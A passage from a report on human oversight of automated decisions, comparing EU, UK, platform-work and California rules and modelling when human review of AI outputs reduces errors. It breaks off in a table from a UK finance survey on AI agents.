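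The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's summary in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers personal data, AI training and cookies and mentions no change to Article 22, which is consistent with the earlier drafts. Negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has its own position, which Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects in February 2027. Parliament could still revive the Commission's version, but for now Article 22 applies as it stands.

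### The EU AI Act

A recruiter's careful review can take a decision outside Article 22, but the AI Act still applies to the software. The act regulates "high-risk" systems whether they make decisions or only assist with them. In employment, these include systems that filter applications, evaluate candidates, inform promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or monitor performance. Systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work and pose no significant risk are exempt, unless they profile people. Software that ranks job applicants will therefore rarely qualify for the exemption.

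Article 14 is addressed to providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name. They must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures may be part of the product or may be instructions for the customer to follow. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and detect malfunctions;
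- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system safely.

Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. An employer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and inform workers and their representatives before introducing it at work. Fines for breaching Article 14 or Article 26 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A provider may not sell a high-risk system in the EU unless the system meets Article 14.

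The two articles divide the work sensibly, since only the provider can add an override button or a display of uncertain cases, and only the employer can give a recruiter time to use them. But this division still allows the failure of tracing in the scheduling example, where the vendor and the managers each relied on the other. The provider can comply by making oversight possible, and the employer by appointing a trained recruiter, without either having an explicit duty to find out how many wrong rankings that recruiter corrects.

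Article 14 also doesn't generally require anyone to look at each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law may waive this in policing, migration, border control and asylum. For recruitment software, an overseer who watches the overall pattern of rankings and can intervene may be enough.

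None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for employment systems, but an amending regulation adopted in July, known as the omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027, as Rijo explains. For high-risk systems that fall under product safety law, such as those in some machinery, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR continues to apply.

### The Platform Work Directive

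The EU has gone furthest in protecting people who get their work through an app, such as couriers and drivers. Its 2024 Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise such work in the EU, wherever they are based. Most of the directive's rules on algorithms protect the self-employed as well as employees.

Under Article 10, a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that causes equivalent harm. Neither consent nor contractual necessity removes this requirement. A platform may use fraud software to flag a driver, but a human must decide whether to deactivate the driver's account.

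For other decisions, such as who is offered which delivery, Article 10 requires oversight of the system. At least every two years, the platform and workers' representatives must together evaluate how individual decisions that its systems make or support affect the people who work through it. The platform must have enough staff for this, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps, which may include changing or abandoning the system. The overseers are also protected from dismissal and discipline for doing this work, a safeguard missing from the other laws discussed here. Without it, a reviewer who fears for their job may well let a bad decision stand.

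Article 11 requires the platform to explain to the worker decisions that its systems take or support, and to name a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss them. For the most serious decisions, including suspension and refusal of payment, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can request a review and must receive a substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. Data protection authorities can impose fines up to the GDPR's ceiling.

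The phrase "by a human being" is the weak point, because Article 10 sets out what overseers of the system need but does not expressly extend this to the employee who ends a driver's account. A platform might have someone confirm 200 deactivations an hour and claim that a human being made each decision. Courts could borrow the 2018 guidelines to reject that argument, since a decision without actual human influence is solely automated under the GDPR. The duty to give reasons also helps, because a person who has to explain a deactivation in writing at least needs to know why it happened.

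Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Couriers in countries that have done so can rely on the national law, but those elsewhere are in a poor position, because a directive does not by itself impose obligations on a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and couriers still have Article 22 of the GDPR. The Commission can take a late government to court, and people who suffer loss can sometimes claim damages from the state, but all of these routes are slow for a courier who has just lost an account.

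### California

The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology apply from 1 January 2027. They cover for-profit businesses whose revenue or data use exceeds certain thresholds, and protect employees, contractors and job applicants as well as customers. The rules apply to decisions such as hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal.

The rules apply when a technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

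A business that fails the test can keep using the technology, but it must notify people beforehand, explain on request how the technology reached a decision about them, and, with wide exceptions, let them opt out. It need not offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a qualified human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. An employer also need not offer one for hiring software that it uses solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, provided the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

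Earlier drafts also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but the regulator dropped that wording in 2025. In California, recruitment software falls outside the rules if a recruiter analyses the score and the CV and has the power to depart from the score, even if the recruiter nearly always follows it. In the EU, under SCHUFA, the same pattern of reliance could mean that the score counts as the decision.

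### The tests side by side

| Test | Timing | Authority | Competence | Information | Individual or system level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | While the decision is being made | To change the decision | Enough to change the decision | All the relevant data | Each decision |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D, with the ICO's draft guidance | Before the decision applies to the person | Discretion to alter the decision | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | The data and factors behind the decision | Each decision |
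| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | While the system is in use | To disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system | Competence and training, awareness of automation bias | The system's capacities and limits, and how to read its output | Mainly the system |
| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Before an account is restricted or closed; on request after other important decisions; evaluation every two years | To override automated decisions | Competence and training | Effects on workers; facts and reasons for individual decisions | Both |
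| California | Before the decision is made or changed | To make or change the decision | Knowing how to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | Each decision |

The laws differ more in their consequences than in their wording. In the earlier example, a recruiter reads 50 of 1,000 files. In the EU, rejecting the other 950 applicants is unlawful unless an exception applies, and the contract exception is doubtful with 1,000 applications. In Britain, the rejections are lawful if the employer provides the safeguards and uses no special category data. In California, the employer must give notice and may owe applicants an opt-out or an appeal. Under the AI Act, from December 2027, the employer could meet its oversight duties without anyone reading the 950 files.

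No test in the table sets a minimum time per case, although lack of time is one of the most common reasons reviews become a formality. The AI Act's duty to give overseers "necessary support" could be read to include time, as could the ICO's insistence that involvement be active. An employer would still have to decide whether 90 seconds per application is enough.

### Green's objection

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green thinks better wording cannot fix rules of this kind. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies from various countries. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some emphasised that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. All relied on people's ability to oversee algorithms. Green argued from earlier research that people mostly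 lack this ability, since they tend to defer to algorithms when they should not and often make the result worse when they override them.

On Green's account, oversight rules can do harm as well as fail to help. They give a public agency a reason to adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have found too risky or controversial, because a person will supposedly catch the mistakes. When a mistake gets through, that person becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking blame that would otherwise fall on the agency and the vendor.

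Green proposed moving the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and produce evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. It would then have to submit that justification to public, democratic review before adopting the system. If the evidence showed that the proposed oversight did not work, the agency would have to find another form of oversight or do without the algorithm.

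Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the objection applies to rules that assume oversight is effective, and that a rule could require proof instead. For instance, a regulator could require an employer to plant errors such as misread qualifications, report the share that reviewers catch, and suspend the software if that share is too low. The AI Act already provides a legal basis, because Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively". Technical standards or guidance could specify how to measure effectiveness.

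The reply is good, but making it means conceding much of what Green wanted, since Green's own first step includes evidence. It also works better for some mistakes than for others. There is a right way to read a degree certificate, but a judgement of someone's potential usually has no right answer to test against, so a recruiter could pass the test and still approve a ranking that undervalues a whole group of applicants. Employers would need a separate check for that, such as comparing results across groups.

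The remaining disagreement is about who decides. Green wrote about public agencies, which answer to voters, and a private employer has no obvious equivalent of democratic approval. Consultation with workers' representatives comes closest, and the Platform Work Directive includes them in the regular evaluation but gives them no veto. Most of the laws above also place the burden differently than Green does. Under them, an employer that trains its recruiters, gives them authority and shows them the files can argue that it has met the test without ever measuring whether they catch mistaken rejections.

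## Models of which tasks to give to AI and which outputs to review

Whether a recruiter's review reduces mistaken rejections depends on how often the software is wrong, how many wrong outputs the recruiter corrects, and how many right ones the recruiter changes. An employer that knows these numbers can compare four ways of organising the work: a person decides every case alone, the AI decides every case alone, a person reviews every AI output, or the AI decides most cases and leaves the rest to a person. Economists and computer scientists have built models of this choice, and the simplest uses only arithmetic.

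### When review reduces errors

Suppose software reads 1,000 job applications and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether each applicant holds the nursing qualification the post requires. A recruiter reviews every answer. The software's error rate is *e*. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong answers the recruiter corrects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of right answers the recruiter wrongly changes.

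Two kinds of error remain after the review. The recruiter misses some wrong answers, which make up e(1 − d) of all cases, and spoils some right ones, which make up (1 − e)f. The final error rate is therefore:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review helps only if this is lower than e, which means that the recruiter must correct more answers than they spoil: ed > (1 − e)f. Rearranging gives a threshold for the software's error rate:

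e > f / (d + f)

The table works through an invented example in which the recruiter catches 40% of wrong answers and wrongly changes 3% of right ones.

| Per 1,000 applications | Software wrong in 20% of cases | Software wrong in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before review | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 80 | 20 |
| Right answers wrongly changed | 24 | 28.5 |
| Errors after review | 144 | 58.5 |

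The same recruiter, working equally well, removes 56 errors in one case and adds 8.5 in the other. Review reduces errors only when the AI's error rate is above 0.03 / 0.43, or about 7%. Below that, right answers so outnumber wrong ones that even rare false overrides add more errors than the corrections remove.

This makes the false override rate more important than it may seem. With the more accurate software, raising the catch rate from 40% to 60% would reduce errors from 58.5 to 48.5, while lowering the false override rate from 3% to 1% would reduce them to 39.5. An employer that trains reviewers only to spot mistakes may be trying to improve the less important rate, especially if the training also makes reviewers more suspicious of right answers.

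The calculation assumes that every error matters equally and that changing a wrong answer makes it right. The second assumption is true of a yes-or-no question but not of a badly written report. The calculation also assumes that d and f stay the same when the software improves, which is doubtful because the remaining errors may be the hardest to see.

The catch rate also depends on whether the reviewer has information that the software lacks. If an applicant has invented a qualification, a recruiter who reads the same CV as the software will probably miss the lie too. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat the AI's recommendation as independent of their own judgement, even though both rest partly on the same evidence. A recruiter who makes this mistake will take the software's agreement as confirmation, although it mostly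 repeats what the recruiter already had from the CV.

Reviewing the software's output is not justified if the person would do better alone, even when review reduces errors. Suppose the recruiter, working alone, is wrong in 12% of cases. With the less accurate software, review lowers the error rate from 20% to 14.4%, but the employer would do better to have the recruiter work alone. With the more accurate software, the software alone does better than either the recruiter alone or the software with review. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which combining a person with an AI tended to beat both when the person was stronger, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Most of those experiments used simpler systems than today's.

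### Adding the costs of errors and of review time

Counting errors can give the wrong answer when some errors cost much more than others. Let L be the cost of a wrong output that takes effect, M the cost of a false override, and c the cost of the time it takes to review one output. Review is worth paying for if:

edL > (1 − e)fM + c

Suppose software approves suppliers' invoices and a clerk can hold any that look wrong. Paying a bad invoice costs the company £500, holding a good one costs £20 in delay and apologies, and each review takes £2 of the clerk's time. Of the invoices the software approves, 5% are bad, and the clerk has the same catch and false override rates as the recruiter. For every 1,000 approved invoices, the clerk stops 20 bad payments, which saves £10,000, and holds 28.5 good invoices, which costs £570. The reviews cost £2,000. Review therefore saves the company a net £7,430,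 even though it increases the number of errors.

Review can also cost more than it saves. If every error costs £20 and the software is wrong 20% of the time, review removes 56 errors per 1,000 cases and saves £1,120, but the clerk's time costs £2,000.

Whether review is worth paying for depends on whose losses the organisation counts. A wrongly rejected applicant may lose a year's salary, while the employer loses only the difference in value between that applicant and the next one on the list. An employer that counts only its own losses in L will therefore be too quick to conclude that review is a waste of money. This is one reason for the law to require review that an employer would not choose to pay for.

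### Why reviewers may check less as AI improves

A reviewer who rarely finds anything has less reason to look. A small model of effort shows how strong this effect could be. Let *a* be the reviewer's effort, measured as the share of wrong outputs they catch. The burden of this effort is *ka*²/2, so each further increase is harder than the one before. Catching an error is worth *b* to the reviewer, as a bonus or professional satisfaction. Since a share *e* of outputs are wrong, the expected reward from effort is *eba*.

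A little more effort adds eb to the reward and ka to the cost. The reviewer stops where the two are equal, at a = eb/k. The catch rate is then proportional to the AI's error rate. If b/k is 4, the model gives these results:

| AI error rate | Share of errors caught | Missed errors, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 4% |
| 12.5% | 50% | 6.25% |
| 10% | 40% | 6% |
| 5% | 20% | 4% |
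| 2% | 8% | 1.84% |

Halving the AI's error rate from 20% to 10% raises missed errors from 4% to 6% of cases, because the reviewer's effort halves too. Missed errors fall below their original level only when the AI's error rate drops below 5%. An organisation could therefore buy a better system, keep the same reviewers and get worse results until further upgrades improve them.

These numbers are illustrative, and other values of b/k would move the peak. The model assumes that the reviewer knows the AI's error rate, cares only about catching errors and the effort it takes, and never makes a correct output wrong. A reviewer who would feel terrible about missing even one error has a large b and keeps checking for longer. The direction of the effect does not depend on the reviewer being lazy, since the reviewer in the model responds sensibly to the rewards.

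The employer could raise those rewards, but to keep the catch rate at 80% after the AI's error rate halves, it must double b. The reviewer then earns the same total reward for half as many catches, so each caught error costs the employer twice as much. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that Bastani and Cachon (2025) analysed this as a contract problem and found that a more reliable AI can make vigilance harder to encourage. The employer could also raise the expected return from looking by planting known errors in the queue and rewarding reviewers for finding them, although Bainbridge's warning about lost trust applies.

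*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* drops the assumption that workers know how good the AI is. In the small model above, a reviewer who believes the error rate is 5% when it is 20% will catch only a fifth of the errors, and so miss errors in 16% of all cases. A reviewer who learned to distrust an old version, and still expects a 20% error rate from a new version whose rate is 10%, will miss errors in only 2% of cases.

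People may also accept advice that they know is worse than their own judgement, to save effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who chooses between accepting the AI's answer and solving the problem unaided. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, the person would be right 85% of the time, and a right answer earns them £10. Solving the problem earns only 50p more on average, so a person who would need £1 to make the effort worthwhile will accept the AI's answer. The paper proposes a bonus for decisions that people make independently. The bonus should not reward every departure from the AI, because that would also encourage people to override correct answers.

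*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who can give the final say over a decision to an AI or an employee. The AI's choices fit the employer's aims more closely, while the employee has their own preferences but can find out useful facts by making an effort. The employee has little reason to make that effort if the findings will not affect the decision. An employer that wants this effort is therefore more likely to give the employee authority, to invest less in making the AI reliable, and even to adopt a biased AI. In this model, the employee's authority is useful because it motivates them to investigate, even if their judgement is no better than the AI's. This gives employers a practical reason to meet the legal requirement that a reviewer be able to change the decision.

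### Sending only some cases to a person

Reviewing every output wastes effort if the AI can identify which of its answers are doubtful. Suppose the software from the earlier example, which makes 50 errors in 1,000 applications, marks 200 of its answers as uncertain, and those 200 contain 40 of the errors. If the recruiter reviews only the uncertain answers, with the same 40% catch rate and 3% false override rate, 24 of those 40 errors remain and the recruiter adds 4.8 new ones. With the 10 errors in the 800 unreviewed answers, the total is 38.8.

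| Arrangement | Cases that take up a person's time | Errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1,000 | 120 |
| AI alone | 0 | 50 |
| AI with review of every output | 1,000 | 58.5 |
| AI with review of the 200 uncertain outputs | 200 | 38.8 |

Selective routing works best here because the recruiter reviews the cases where the software's error rate is 20%, well above the 7% threshold, and skips the 800 cases where it is only 1.25%. The advantage could disappear if the cases that are hard for the software are also hard for people. If the recruiter caught only 20% of the errors among the uncertain answers and wrongly changed 6% of the right ones, the total would be 51.6 errors, slightly more than with the software alone.

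Routing also motivates reviewers. In the effort model, a reviewer who sees every case, 5% of them wrong, catches a fifth of the errors and misses 40 of the 50. A reviewer who sees only the uncertain cases, and knows that 20% of them are wrong, catches four-fifths of the errors and misses 8 of 40. Another 10 errors are in the cases nobody reviews, so 18 errors are missed in total, less than half as many as without routing, and the reviewer checks only a fifth of the cases.

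*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested all these arrangements in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false, with money at stake for accuracy. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers adjusted its estimates so that, for example, 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true.

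Their method depends on measuring how often people classify a statement correctly after seeing a given AI estimate of the chance that it is true. They compared this with the accuracy of simply following the AI, which is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the AI, since they could always copy its answer. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. When the AI put the chance at 50%, and so could only have guessed, people were right 62% of the time. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had copied its answer.

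The researchers used these results to design policies for a second stage with new participants:

| Arrangement | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 68.9% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| Person decides every case after seeing the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident, person decides the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, person decides the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

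People were more accurate with the AI's help, but still less accurate than the AI alone. Dividing the cases between people and the AI was the most accurate arrangement, and showing people the AI's estimates for their cases made no statistically detectable difference. People's knowledge added something, though dividing the cases was only 1.6 percentage points more accurate than using the AI alone. The first-stage measurements also predicted the accuracy of all five policies that involved people to within 1.6 points, so an employer might be able to use such measurements to compare designs without trying each one.

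As the effort model predicts, participants spent about 40% less time on statements when the AI was certain they were true than when it was completely unsure. But Agarwal and colleagues found that this did little harm to the quality of people's own information. The larger problem was that participants trusted their own research too much. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 points for correcting their slight neglect of the AI's estimates.

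Professionals may make different mistakes. An earlier working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight and ignored its overlap with their own. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), a post on an economics blog, quotes the paper's conclusion that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, each case should go either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. The two studies give different causes for the problem but recommend similar designs.

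Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the effects of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, which classified 86.4% of the statements correctly when it could search the web. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but its benefit over full automation would shrink from 2.3 points to 0.4. Having people decide every case with the AI's help would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These projections are based on how participants behaved in 2024, and they assume that people respond to an estimate of 90% the same way whichever model produces it. People who knew they were working with a much better AI might defer to it more.

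The experiment used amateurs and statements with known answers, and it counted all errors equally. Selective routing is riskier when a confident mistake can do serious harm, because nobody reviews the cases where the AI is confident. It also depends on the AI's confidence being accurate, which an organisation can check only by having people review a sample of the cases it doesn't route to them. Selective routing also has legal consequences when the decisions are about people. Under the British regulator's draft guidance, decisions on the 800 applications that the recruiter never sees would be solely automated.

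### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold uses information only about the AI. Suppose the recruitment software reports 70% confidence in its answers for two kinds of case: scanned certificates that it can barely read, and foreign qualifications that may be equivalent to the one required. A recruiter gets 95% of the certificates right but only 60% of the foreign qualifications. A threshold of 75% sends both kinds to the recruiter, although the software would do better than the recruiter on the foreign qualifications.

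Learning to defer is a family of machine learning methods for this problem. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces it to work by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri in 2016, who trained a predictor together with a rule for when it should withhold its answer, and to Madras and colleagues, who in 2018 took human experts' decisions into account. The training data contain the right answer to each past case and the answer a person gave. If the system keeps a case, it receives a penalty when its own answer is wrong. If it defers, it receives a penalty when the person's answer is wrong, plus any penalty for using the person's time. Training adjusts the predictor and the deferral rule together to minimize the total penalty. In the example, the system would learn to pass on the certificates and keep the foreign qualifications. Training can also make the system worse at certificates if that makes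 it better at the cases it keeps.

The total cost is hard to minimise directly because a slight change to the rule usually reassigns no cases. The cost then stays the same, which gives no indication of how to improve the rule. Researchers therefore minimise a smoother substitute and try to prove that doing so leads to a good rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* reports that, even with a single expert, several widely used substitutes are not guaranteed to find a perfect rule when one exists among the rules under consideration. Later versions fix this, and others extend the method to several experts with different skills and costs.

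In practice, few employers have the data on people that this approach needs, which is a record of their recruiters' decisions on thousands of cases whose right answers are also known. People may also behave differently from the record once the system starts choosing their cases. Agarwal and colleagues made this criticism of the wider approach, often called algorithmic triage, and tested it. Based on the accuracy of people working without the AI, participants would be expected to be right 61% of the time about statements that the AI rated as probably false. When the researchers told participants the AI's rating of those statements, they were right 73% of the time. Reviewers learn something from the fact that a case has reached them, and they may also try harder or get tired. An organisation that installs a deferral system should expect to measure its reviewers' performance again afterwards.

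### Spending a limited review budget

Organisations often have a fixed number of reviewer hours. If they can estimate the terms in the cost formula for each kind of output, they should start with the reviews that save the most money per minute. A two-minute check that saves £6 on average comes before a ten-minute check that saves £15. This can mean reviewing a fairly reliable output with expensive errors before an unreliable one whose errors cost little.

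An organisation usually doesn't know where its AI is unreliable until people have checked some of the AI's work. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, designed an algorithm that estimates where the AI is unreliable while allocating the budget for human input. Their main example is a company that uses a language model to predict how customers will answer a survey, then pays for some real answers to correct the predictions. The aim is to estimate the average answer to every question as accurately as possible.

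If the company knew how difficult each question was, it could use a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. It would buy human answers to each question in proportion to √(wA/c), where w is the question's importance, c is the price of an answer, and A is the question's difficulty, measured as the variation in people's answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions. If importance and price are equal, a question four times as difficult as another gets twice as many answers. A is unknown at the start, but each human answer improves the estimate for its question and gives some information about the question's difficulty. At each step, the algorithm buys an answer to the question where it could plausibly gain the most accuracy for the money, which leads it to explore questions with little data so far.

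On artificial data, this matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer human answers. On a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, the reduction was at most 4.5%. Difficulty varied tenfold in the real survey, but the ideal number of answers depends on the square root of difficulty, so it varied only about threefold. When Ye and colleagues constructed scenarios in which importance, price and difficulty all varied, the algorithm's error was up to 40% lower than that of an equal split. An organisation whose tasks are fairly similar therefore loses little by dividing its budget equally.

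The algorithm estimates averages and does not identify which individual outputs need correcting. An employer could adapt the idea to estimate how often its software misreads nursing certificates compared with driving licences, and use that to decide which type of document to review.

### When tasks depend on one another

All these models treat cases or tasks as separate. But in many jobs, one badly done task ruins the rest, as when a lawyer drafts an excellent contract for a deal the client didn't want. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modelled this kind of production by multiplying the quality of the tasks together. He named the theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

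Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation* (2026), apply the idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among such tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. They call this the focus mechanism. Suppose a job has three tasks, and a worker who divides the day equally among them achieves a quality of 0.8 in each. The quality of the whole is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51. If a machine takes over one task and does it slightly worse, at 0.7, but the extra time raises the worker's quality in the other two to 0.9, the quality of the whole rises to 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.57.

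So it can make sense to automate a task that the machine does worse than the person, though a Fitts-style comparison would rule this out. Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that automating one task changes the return to automating others, so firms may need to adopt several tools at once. In *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), Gans gives the example of a radiologist who no longer has to do routine triage and can spend more time on diagnoses that require combining many kinds of information.

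Review can cancel this benefit. If the worker in the example spends all the freed time checking the machine's work and raises its quality from 0.7 to 0.8, the other two tasks stay at 0.8 and overall quality returns to 0.51. Because review takes time, adding a check to an already full job may make the person's other work worse.

Organisations can reduce checking by letting the AI do several steps in a row and reviewing only the last step's output. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. The AI could do the three middle steps as a chain, and the data scientist would check only the report. In the paper's model, this check takes the same effort however many steps come before it, so the only drawback of adding a step is a lower chance that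 the whole chain succeeds.

Suppose the analysis would take the data scientist 30 minutes. Handing it to the AI as well raises the chance of a failed report from 5% to 10%, and a failed report takes two hours to fix. This adds an average of six minutes of repair time, which is less than the 30 minutes saved, so the firm gives the analysis to the AI even if the data scientist would do it better. Consistent with this, Demirer and colleagues found that people are more likely to give the AI a particular kind of step when it also does the neighbouring steps.

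The final output may not reveal errors made earlier in the chain. A report based on last year's data can read as well as one based on this year's. A reviewer who sees only the final output may catch almost none of these errors, and finding them requires checking the earlier steps, which the reviewer was supposed to be able to skip. The chain therefore saves time safely only when early mistakes are visible in the final output.

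### Does checking mean doing the work again?

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper on policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that much of the work now going to AI yields no real saving. They accept that a person can usefully oversee a narrow system such as a face-matching tool, which produces a score with a known error rate. The officer decides whether the match makes sense given everything else they know, without checking the calculation.

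General-purpose AI, such as a language model that summarises evidence, does analysis that the officer would otherwise have done. Relins and Birks reason that to find a mistake in it, a reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out. A reviewer who already knows it didn't need the AI, and one who has to work it out repeats the work that the AI was meant to save. An organisation must therefore choose between the full productivity gain and meaningful oversight. They recommend pausing operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until researchers have developed ways to evaluate it for particular police tasks.

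Checking work often takes much less time than doing it. A hard sudoku might take an evening to solve but only a minute to check. To model the time involved, let p be the time a person needs to do the task, v the time needed to check the AI's version, and r the share of versions that fail the check and have to be redone by hand. Using the AI saves time if v + rp < p. For a task that takes an hour, with one version in five failing, the AI saves time as long as checking takes less than 48 minutes, so even a slow, thorough check can be worthwhile.

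AI can save time even when the reviewer already knows the answer, so it is not necessarily redundant in those cases. An officer who attended a burglary may need 40 minutes to write it up. Because the officer knows what happened, they can read an AI draft in five minutes and notice that it puts the broken window on the wrong side of the house.

Checking a text for omissions is much harder when nobody has read the source material, and can take nearly as much work as writing the text. What the text does contain is often quick to check. Suppose an AI reduces 300 pages of witness statements to two. If the summary says that a witness saw a red car and gives a page number, an officer can check this in seconds. But if it leaves out that another witness later withdrew an identification, nothing in the summary points to the omission, and the officer can be sure of finding it only by reading all 300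 pages.

Even in programming, where automated tests might seem to make checking easy, AI-written code can pass the tests and still be unfit for use. Relins and Birks cite research from 2025 in which this was often the case. Estimates of what AI saves frequently ignore the work of checking. Margondai and colleagues point out that the widely repeated claim that AI completes professional tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper than people is based only on the cost of running the model. It leaves out specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it into other work.

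Relins and Birks also object that open-ended writing has no agreed standard of correctness. This applies to the error-rate formula too, because nobody can say what e, d and f are for a summary that is accurate in every sentence but misleading as a whole. An organisation can still usefully measure some kinds of error. Experienced officers could agree that omitting a withdrawn identification is an error, then count how often summaries leave one out and how often reviewers notice, even if they never agree on whether the tone was fair.

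Their argument therefore holds for only some tasks, and a police force cannot tell which from the type of AI alone. It would have to time how long a sufficiently thorough check takes. If an officer takes 50 minutes to check a summary properly, would have taken an hour to write it, and has to rewrite one in five, the AI adds an average of two minutes per summary. If the check takes five minutes and the rewrite rate is the same, the AI appears to save 43 minutes per summary, but the force should find out which errors a five-minute check misses before counting that time as saved.

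## Surveys and usage records of how organisations divide the work

Most businesses that use AI say in surveys that a person checks its output. These answers come from managers describing their own firms. AI companies' logs record how much of a task a user handed over, regardless of what the user's employer reports. But the logs usually end when the AI delivers its output, which is when most checking starts.

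### What British businesses say about checking

For its *AI Adoption Research*, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a telephone survey of 3,500 private businesses, most with at least five employees. Interviewers spoke to the person responsible for technology at each business between February and May 2025. About one business in six used AI. Of the 700 in the sample that did, 67% reported significant human input or checking of AI outputs, 17% some, 10% a little and 2% none. DSIT's headline figure of 84% combines the first two groups.

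Input is not the same as checking, though, because an employee can write a detailed prompt and publish the result unread. It is also unclear exactly what the interviewers asked, because the published chart shows the wording of a different question. The answers also cover all of a business's uses of AI together, so a firm that edits its AI-written marketing copy line by line but never looks at the CVs its AI rejects could truthfully report significant checking. This matters because 26% of the businesses that used AI or planned to, and 53% of the large ones, said these uses included human resources.

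DSIT also commissioned 100 longer interviews, which give more detail on the checking. Most businesses said someone always reviewed the output, but the reviewer was usually the employee who had asked for it. One very small firm used ChatGPT to write blog posts and relied on whoever generated a post to know enough about the subject to proofread it. Only a few businesses had a set procedure, typically a checklist. Some did no checking, mostly because they used AI rarely or had only just started. A large industrial firm thought its use of ChatGPT needed no oversight because staff mainly used it to save time.

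Informal checking can work well, because an employee who knows the subject, like the police officer who attended the burglary, may notice a mistake in seconds. But a business that leaves checking to each employee probably keeps no record of what they corrected, so its manager can report that checking happens without knowing whether it finds any mistakes. The manager may also not know about all the AI in use. DSIT acknowledged that its survey could not measure shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without their employer's knowledge.

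These answers mostly describe people reading text they had requested. Among businesses using AI in early 2025, 85% used it to process or generate language, while only 7% used AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions with little supervision.

### Automated decisions in British finance

Financial firms have gone further with agents, and their regulators have asked more precise questions. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) describes a survey of 118 firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. The firms reported that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning the system could make a range of decisions alone but was designed to leave critical or ambiguous ones to a person. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

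The regulators published their next survey on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms took part and 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. A firm could choose more than one of these descriptions:

| What the firm's AI agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
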